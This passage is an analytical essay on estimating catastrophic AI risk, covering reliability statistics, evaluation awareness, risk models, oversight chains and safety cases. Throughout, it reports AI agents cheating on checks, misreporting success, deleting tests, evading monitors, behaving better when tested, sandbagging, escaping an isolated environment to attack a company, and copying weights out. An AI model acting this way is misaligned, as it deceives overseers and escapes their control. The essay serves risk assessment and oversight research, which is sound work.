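A tester usually knows something about a system before the test starts. Bayesian statistics takes this into account by starting from a degree of belief, called the prior, and revising it in the light of the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like an earlier record of a failures in b hours. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of surviving another t hours is

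((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance is 50% for another 1,000 and about 0.1% for another million.

They then calculated what somebody must have believed before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example the person had already put the chance at 46%, and in another at 49.9%, so almost all of the assurance came from the prior belief rather than the test.

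A strong prior therefore needs its own justification. One possible justification is the developer's track record. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last ten models all proved safe, the chance that the next is unsafe would be 1 in 12. Reducing that to 1 in 100 million would take about 100 million safe models. The formula is crude, because people usually know more about a method than how often it has worked. But it also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini consider that optimistic even for ordinary software, since nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A superintelligence would differ from its predecessors in the ability that makes it dangerous. Combining the track record with a long failure-free test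 gives a better result than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini do not consider it dramatically better.

The most useful prior would rest on a good reason to think that a whole type of failure cannot happen. A 2011 article calls this evidence for a "probability of perfection". Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system cannot fail in a certain way, and thinks that otherwise it would fail about once in 100,000 hours. A thousand hours without such a failure would lower the assessor's probability that it can happen only from 1% to 0.99%. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere had no test record and relied on an argument from known physics. For a neural network, a comparable argument would probably need evidence from inside the network.

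### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of later use. A failure rate depends on the environment as well as the system, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Operating systems, for example, crashed much more often at some sites than at others. AI models do a far wider range of work, and developers often cannot predict what it will be.

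AI models can cheat far more often in teams than when tested alone. A study from November, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined "reward hacking", meaning cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It covered 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, each a copy of a model working alone or in a team. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A company that tested its agents one at a time could therefore report an accurate low rate of cheating, then deploy them in teams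 where the rate was many times higher. More tests of single agents would measure the low rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher one.

Data from real use avoids this problem, but it can only be collected after the system is deployed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

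The failure rate may also change while the system runs. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, because an AI system can find and exploit ways of failing that nobody had identified. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant rate and said that a changing rate would require even more testing.

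### Models that recognise the test

A model may also be able to distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better in the tests, they do not measure how it would behave in real use.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat. Those models are now well out of date, and more capable ones may be better at telling the two apart.

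Recognising a test matters only if it affects behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI from the same year, examined whether it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 types of test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models noticing the tests, so 0.4% may be too low an estimate for real use.

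Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims and is hiding them. If such a model would recognise every test and behave well, a clean record is equally likely with or without the aims, so the assessor's estimate should still be 10% after a billion tests. If it would instead misbehave in one test in 1,000, independently each time, then by Bayes' rule 3,000 clean tests would reduce the estimate to about 0.5%. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore worthwhile, but 0.5% is still thousands of times higher than a limit of 1 in a million.

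### A catastrophe that cannot appear in the data

Any record that people examine will contain no human extinctions, and the years they have survived are far too few failure-free trials to show that a catastrophe is rare enough. A reliability engineer writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that an assessor has no past cases of humanity building a superintelligent machine from which to estimate a failure rate.

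Testers have to count milder failures and infer the risk of catastrophe from them. Nuclear regulators can do this with core damage because engineers understand how it could lead to a release of radiation. Mild failures of AI systems are easy to find. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. People regained control and nobody died. But no one can measure how many such incidents to expect for every one that people could not stop. The number might be in the millions, or it might depend almost entirely on how capable the agents are, in which case testers could learn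 little about a superintelligence from incidents with today's models.

### Current measurements beside the ceilings

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, directly measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The highest, according to Faisal, was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

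The results are imprecise even at this level. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. Tests can also miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts may overlook some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, n clean runs support a rate below 3.75/n instead of 3/n. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure, no number of clean runs can show that such failures are rare.

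GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is 800,000 times Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million, but that ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Gray Swan measures cheating per run, and almost all of that cheating does little harm, whereas Russell's ceiling is for catastrophes per year. A model could cheat often without endangering anyone, or never cheat in these scenarios and still be dangerous in others.

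The comparison does show how far the measurements fall short of the proof a ceiling would require. Good current tests can distinguish a model that cheats in 1% of runs from one that cheats in 50%. By the rule of three, even a perfect score over 1,000 runs would support an upper bound of only 0.3%. Developers also want to eliminate cheating and can often detect it, yet they have not succeeded in any of the models tested. A claim that a much more serious and less visible failure is millions of times rarer must rest on grounds other than tests like these.

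Tests are much better at showing that a system is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe enough. One confirmed attempt to escape human control in 1,000 realistic trials would be enough to reject a superintelligence under any of the proposed ceilings, but 1,000 trials without such an attempt would be far too few to justify building one.

### Guarantees on the long-run rate of losses

Some newer methods seem to avoid the need for a long test by guaranteeing a failure rate while the system is in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a guarantee of this type, from a framework called conformal decision theory. The operator picks a target α for the average loss, where each action's loss lies between 0 and 1. A controller sets how cautious the system must be, λ, and adjusts it after each action:

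new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. After a bad outcome the system becomes more cautious, and after a harmless one it becomes slightly less so. Provided that enough caution would eventually prevent the harm, the average loss ends up at or below α in the long run. This holds even if the environment changes or an adversary picks the situations, which is more than the rule of three can offer. In their experiments, actual violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

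The guarantee suits harms that people can observe and recover from, such as faulty code, but it does not cover a loss that ends the sequence of actions. A system that took 999,999 harmless actions and then killed everyone would technically meet a target average loss of 1 in a million. The controller would have no later actions in which to make up for the loss.

The way the controller learns makes this worse. It keeps reducing caution until a loss occurs, and only the loss shows that it has gone too far. An operator could stop this relaxation by setting α to zero, but the controller would still increase caution only after a loss. The system would therefore be safe from the start only if somebody already knew how much caution was enough.

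## Estimating the risk with models and expert judgement

An assessor can't estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases, so they have to build it from smaller judgements about what could go wrong, through which steps, and how likely each step is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call this risk modelling in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and complain that AI companies mostly publish test scores instead. A high score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, but the output should be the chance of a stated harm, and estimating that chance also requires assumptions about who would use the system, against whom, and what might stop them.

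### The steps of an assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues turned probabilistic risk assessment into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. The assessor begins by listing hazards. A neural network has no components with known functions, so she looks for hazards in the system's capabilities, knowledge and "affordances", meaning the actions its environment makes possible, such as running code or sending email. For each hazard, she traces the pathways to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. She then assigns each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band. The bands are wide, often spanning a factor of ten, because there are no failure records that could support narrower ones. She also records her evidence and assumptions, and the workbook combines the results into a report card.

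Suppose one pathway is that a model copies itself out of its developer's computers and nobody can switch the copies off. The assessor estimates a 1 in 10 chance per year that the model tries, a 1 in 5 chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 1 in 10 chance that people then fail to shut down the copies. Multiplying these gives 1 in 500 per year. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the annual risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 19.

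The second number must also be the chance that monitoring misses an attempt the model actually makes. Unlike a faulty valve, a model that understood its situation might try only when it expected to succeed. Monitoring would then miss nearly every attempt, and the risk would be about 1 in 100 if the other two estimates stayed the same. The total leaves out pathways that nobody has thought of, however dangerous they are. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for them, but its size is also a matter of judgement.

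### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

One of the most detailed published attempts comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each model,

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

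To use invented numbers, 100 gangs that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as large, at $101 million, and overestimating each factor by half would inflate the estimate by the same ratio.

The researchers first used police, government and industry data to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. To measure AI's contribution, they used test tasks from Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

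The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel, and nine accepted. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. Even one type of attack, ransomware against small companies, required about 50 such judgements from each expert. For the other eight types, the researchers instead prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

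A computer then drew many random combinations of values from the experts' ranges, taking each combination from a single expert, and calculated the harm for each. If it had mixed values from different experts, one person's high guesses would often have cancelled out another's low ones, and the result would have looked more certain than the panel was.

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine types of attack when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the average.

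The estimates varied widely. For ransomware against small companies, the one case with both panels, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times that of the simulated experts. A few very high values pulled the humans' average above the middle half of their estimates. They disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and acknowledge that their method deals poorly with rare, extreme losses.

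Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a small check on the experts. The researchers sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with a long record of real attacks.

It is less clear that breaking the problem into narrower questions helps. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of the project, guessed that experts would do better if someone described the AI model to them and asked for the yearly risk. Krys, one of the researchers, replied that the experts found narrower questions easier to judge. Both could be right, since accurate answers to narrow questions can combine into a wrong total if the risk model's structure is wrong.

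Loss of control is harder to model than cybercrime. An assessor of cybercrime can start from attacks that criminals already carry out and ask what AI adds, but according to the companion paper, loss of control has no such baseline. One substitute is to measure milder behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives each of 13 models a risk score and compares it with how often the model fails in contained simulations, such as tests of whether it pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply. The comparison can show whether the score predicts failure in simulations, but somebody still has to judge what a simulated failure implies about a real one.

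### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Another approach is to estimate how often a particular method of controlling AI would work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this as promising research. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this for a strategy that several companies have considered. People would use a trusted AI system to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still, until the chain reached superintelligence.

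They studied four games in which an overseer plays against an opponent that tries to defeat it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden malicious function. In Wargames, another model narrates a story in which the overseer tries to keep an AI system contained. The researchers had various language models play each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent.

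The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of games against an opponent with the same rating, and about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then estimated how skill at each game depends on a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In Debate, greater general ability improved the performance of judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more from extra ability than the overseer did.

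With these relationships they could calculate the success of a whole chain. The overseer has to win at every link, so its chances multiply:

chance that the chain succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A longer chain makes each step easier but adds more places to fail. Suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both players have the same general ability, and the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 800 points behind and wins about 1% of the time. With six steps of 200 points each, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and wins each step 76% of the time, so the whole chain has a 19% chance of success. More than six steps lower the chance again. If the game gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability, extra steps do not help.

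With the best number of steps and a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate looks better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The rates fall further as the final system becomes stronger.

These figures are weak evidence about a real superintelligence. The researchers told the models to play the opponent's role, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The planted code was simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The models played single rounds, and the researchers calculated the results for chains by assuming that the links are independent and the trends linear. However, an overseer fooled at one link might pass its mistake on to the next. Real developers would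 also have advantages the games leave out, such as examining a model's internal workings or stopping the chain when they have doubts. The models, which included GPT-4o, are long out of date. The arithmetic is more durable, since a chain of overseers still needs a high success rate at every link, but so far nobody has measured that rate in realistic conditions.

### The Compton constant and repeated exposure

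Engels and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton's reported limit on the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, calculated this probability to be 90% and wants every company building superintelligence to calculate it too. His figure is close to the failure rates in three of the four games, and if it depends on them, it has the same weaknesses.

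A single probability is not enough if the danger recurs, for example each time a developer brings a stronger system under control. Suppose each exposure has the same chance p of permanent loss of control, and one occurs every τ years. To be in control after t years, people must have come through t/τ exposures without a failure, so the chance is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

This is exponential decay, as with a radioactive substance, and it has a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control is 50%:

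half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance of losing control per exposure | Exposures until the odds are even | Chance of still being in control after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 99.99% |

If each exposure carries a 1% risk of losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half in less than six years with monthly exposures, and in almost 700 years with one exposure per decade. Taking the risk less often can therefore help as much as making each attempt safer. For a 99% chance of keeping control through a century of monthly exposures, the risk each time would have to be about 1 in 120,000.

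The decay depends on p staying the same. If people learned enough from each success to halve the next risk, starting from 10%, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping control forever. The exposures may also not be independent. If the control method has a 10% chance of having a flaw that causes it to fail at the first exposure, and otherwise always works, the chance of keeping control drops to 90% after that exposure and stays there.

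EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* does not assume a constant risk per exposure. In its model, people need AI systems to help them oversee AI, and can rely on that help only while they catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose the help they need to catch up. Small early differences can therefore determine whether control lasts, which an average risk per exposure would not show.

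### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer might someday present a calculation that puts the risk at one in a billion, well under any ceiling discussed so far. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a regulator should not take such a number at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe if the developer's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

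P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100 × 1/1,000),

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Improving the original calculation to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference.

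A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny of the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave out something important, as it did at Castle Bravo. The underlying theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it.

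One of their examples is the Long Island collider. Physicists argued in about 30 steps that the risk of disaster over ten years was at most 1 in 50 million. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The possibility of error would then add more risk than the bound itself, unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about 1 in 150,000.

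The argument relied on the fact that natural particles have struck the moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this effect, they still got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so closing the gap did not reveal a real danger.

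Ord and colleagues take the later and more powerful Large Hadron Collider as their main test case. A co-author of one safety analysis for it spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number. The written analysis was more careful and gave no probability. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them harmless, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars ruled out a danger to the earth. Ord and colleagues considered this combination much stronger than a single argument, but they wanted more work done before the collider started.

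A developer may need several independent arguments to show that the risk is below a very low limit. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that fail independently, are both flawed 1 time in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 100 million, the upper end of Stuart Russell's range for extinction. But if one in ten flaws in the first argument also undermined the second, the total would be about 1 in a million. Arguments about the same AI system can easily share flaws, for example if both rely on the same tests or the same theory of how training shapes a model's aims.

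The 1% figure is also low for a superintelligence. Physicists knew of no likely way for a collider to destroy the earth, so catastrophe was improbable even if the safety argument was flawed. Many AI researchers think a superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody made it safe. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is 10%, the total risk in the first example rises to 1 in 10,000.

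One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nothing suggests dropping the pencil is more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. Their paper could also contain a mistake, but even a 10% chance that its argument is right would substantially raise a risk estimate of one in a billion.

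### Whether the numbers are invented

All these estimates depend on somebody's judgement, and critics object to presenting judgement as a number. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) responds to Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public hears "10%" from a company's head of alignment science as an expert measurement. He would rather researchers explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and call the practice "pseudo-quantification".

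The record of such estimates gives them some support. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such estimates. In one case, two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic started by laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Beard and colleagues still want better estimates rather than none, and recommend wider use of structured expert panels like SaferAI's.

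*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* defends rough numbers with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they must work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. A regulator who approves a superintelligence without estimating the risk has still judged the risk small enough, but nobody else can see how small or why. A written estimate lets critics identify the step they think is wrong, which is one reason Murray and colleagues published theirs.

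I would not want a standard to reject numbers on Gold's grounds, but he is right about how easily people mistake them for measurements.

There are good reasons to write estimates down, but they don't prove that a system meets a ceiling. Rough estimates can support a refusal much better than an approval. If Russell's ceiling is 1 in 100 million, an estimate of 10% would have to be 10 million times too high for the true risk to meet it, while an estimate of one in a billion would only have to be slightly more than ten times too low for the true risk to exceed it.

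### What a regulator should do with an estimate

Koessler and colleagues advise that risk ceilings should only inform decisions about advanced AI, because they consider present risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They argue that a ceiling is still useful because it makes a company state in advance how much risk it will accept, which leaves less room to rationalise a launch later. It also lets developers change their safeguards as better ones appear.

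They would mainly use ceilings to set capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For instance, a government might decide that no model may raise the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. Risk modellers would then work out which abilities could push the risk past that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer would test for those abilities, which is easier than estimating the risk for each model. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way.

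Touzet and colleagues give the estimates a larger role. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the result with a fixed limit before allowing deployment. All five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, also have requirements that apply whatever the calculated odds, such as the rule that no single failure may bring down an airliner. Touzet and colleagues want requirements like this for the worst AI risks as well, but concede that developers cannot give such guarantees for today's opaque models.

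Capability thresholds are most useful for systems well short of superintelligence, where a test can show that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A superintelligence would be past any such threshold by definition. To justify building one, the developer would have to argue directly that its safeguards would hold.

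## How a safety case works and what published examples show

A developer would normally use a safety case to argue that its safeguards will hold. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Regulators in energy and transport had traditionally given companies design rules to follow. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push a company to work out whether its own system was safe. Safety cases then spread to other industries, including defence, aerospace and self-driving cars (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). In a safety case, the company chooses how to argue that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

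There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and such evidence is hard to collect when serious accidents are rare. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners nevertheless think safety cases work.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", and breaks it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety cases often leave out the argument. For example, a model's low score on a biology exam is evidence, but the safety case also has to explain why a model that fails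 the exam could not help a terrorist.

The case must also state its assumptions and when it expires. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer must write a new case after about a year's worth of improvement in prompting and supporting software, or after further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing power.

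Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent for six months, and one worry is that the agent will copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. The agent is good at hacking, so the company cannot argue that the agent is unable to do this. The top claim is that, under the company's restrictions, no full copy of the weights will get out in those six months. The figures below are invented.

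| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the servers that hold the weights | Outside security testers spent three weeks trying and failed | The agent may be a better hacker than the testers, and it has six months |
| Copying the weights out would take at least 50 days | The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the network lets out 20 gigabytes a day | The agent might compress the weights or find a route without the limit |
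| Monitoring would raise an alarm within 50 days | The monitor caught 196 of 200 staged attempts | Staff designed the attempts, and the agent may try something they did not think of |
| Staff would shut the agent down within a day of an alarm | They did so in all five drills | Real alarms would arrive among hundreds of false ones |

One ability could defeat both of the company's layers of protection. The last three claims seem to provide a second layer, because they matter only if the first is false, but an agent skilled enough to break into the servers might also be able to lift the network limit or switch off the monitor. The doubt about the first row is realistic, since OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment in July.

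A reviewer would also question the assumptions the case depends on, such as that nobody will update the agent or give it wider permissions. Busy engineers are likely to do both. If they also use the agent to maintain the software that monitors it, the monitoring depends partly on the agent being trustworthy.

The top claim may be the weakest part because it covers only one harm. Every claim in the table would still be true if the agent stayed on the company's computers and planted a flaw in software the company sells.

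### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

AI researchers would call the coding-agent case a control argument. Much of the present vocabulary comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who sort arguments for the safety of AI into four types. They illustrate each with a reason why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant. A developer might show that a model cannot find security holes in a network even after training on human demonstrations of how to do it.
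- Control: the robber is in jail. The model could do the harm if it were free, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The model could do the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: the head of the security service says the diamond is safe. An AI adviser with a record of good judgement vouches for the model.

To make an inability argument, testers work out how a model could cause a catastrophe, then devise safer "proxy tasks" that any model capable of causing it should be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them, the developer infers that it cannot cause the catastrophe. The inference fails if the testers overlooked an easier method, if the training did not bring out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately did badly. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of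 safety, in which the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

They consider such tests practical and potentially strong evidence, but only for weaker systems. An AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Of the 16 arguments they rate, none gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

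They expect developers to move down the list as AI improves. A trustworthiness argument has to show that rare inputs won't make a model misbehave, and that the model isn't behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Deference becomes relevant when systems are too complex for people to judge directly, but it has its own problems.

A company that runs millions of copies of a model also has to consider them together. Clymer and colleagues propose that the company first show that each part of the system is safe alone, then look for harms that several parts could cause jointly.

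### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a leading model. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do such harm. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to do severe harm this way.

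Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in April in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

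Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 5% of the time. Failure is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness, and somebody who was 50% confident that it does should become 95% confident after seeing it fail. But a model with situational awareness might also fail because it is bad at using the tools in the test, or because it is hiding what it can do. If these possibilities raise its failure rate to 60%, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and the same person should be only 61% confident.

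Those numbers are only an illustration. The reviewers thought real ones would be too subjective to publish, so they graded the evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness in DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use, and DeepMind's conclusion depends on this stronger claim. The two reviewers who did the grading valued the close examination it required but did not find the grades themselves directly useful.

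Several problems explain the grades. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing: whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file to complete a task. Only two of the stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, gave DeepMind's claim much support. Two others were weak evidence against it, and in one of them models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The tests also mostly examined the model alone and in single sessions, whereas a company might give it tools and a memory. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might underperform on purpose but offered no argument to rule this out.

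The reviewers also objected to the argument that, if severe harm requires both abilities, showing that a model lacks one of them is enough. An employer can supply what the model lacks, for example by giving it documents that describe the company's network, so the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that both abilities were missing.

The reviewers' examples of severe harm without stealth are less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur could cause severe harm without stealth. They do count against the headline claim of DeepMind's case that the model "could not cause severe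 harm even if it was misaligned", because that claim does not mention scheming.

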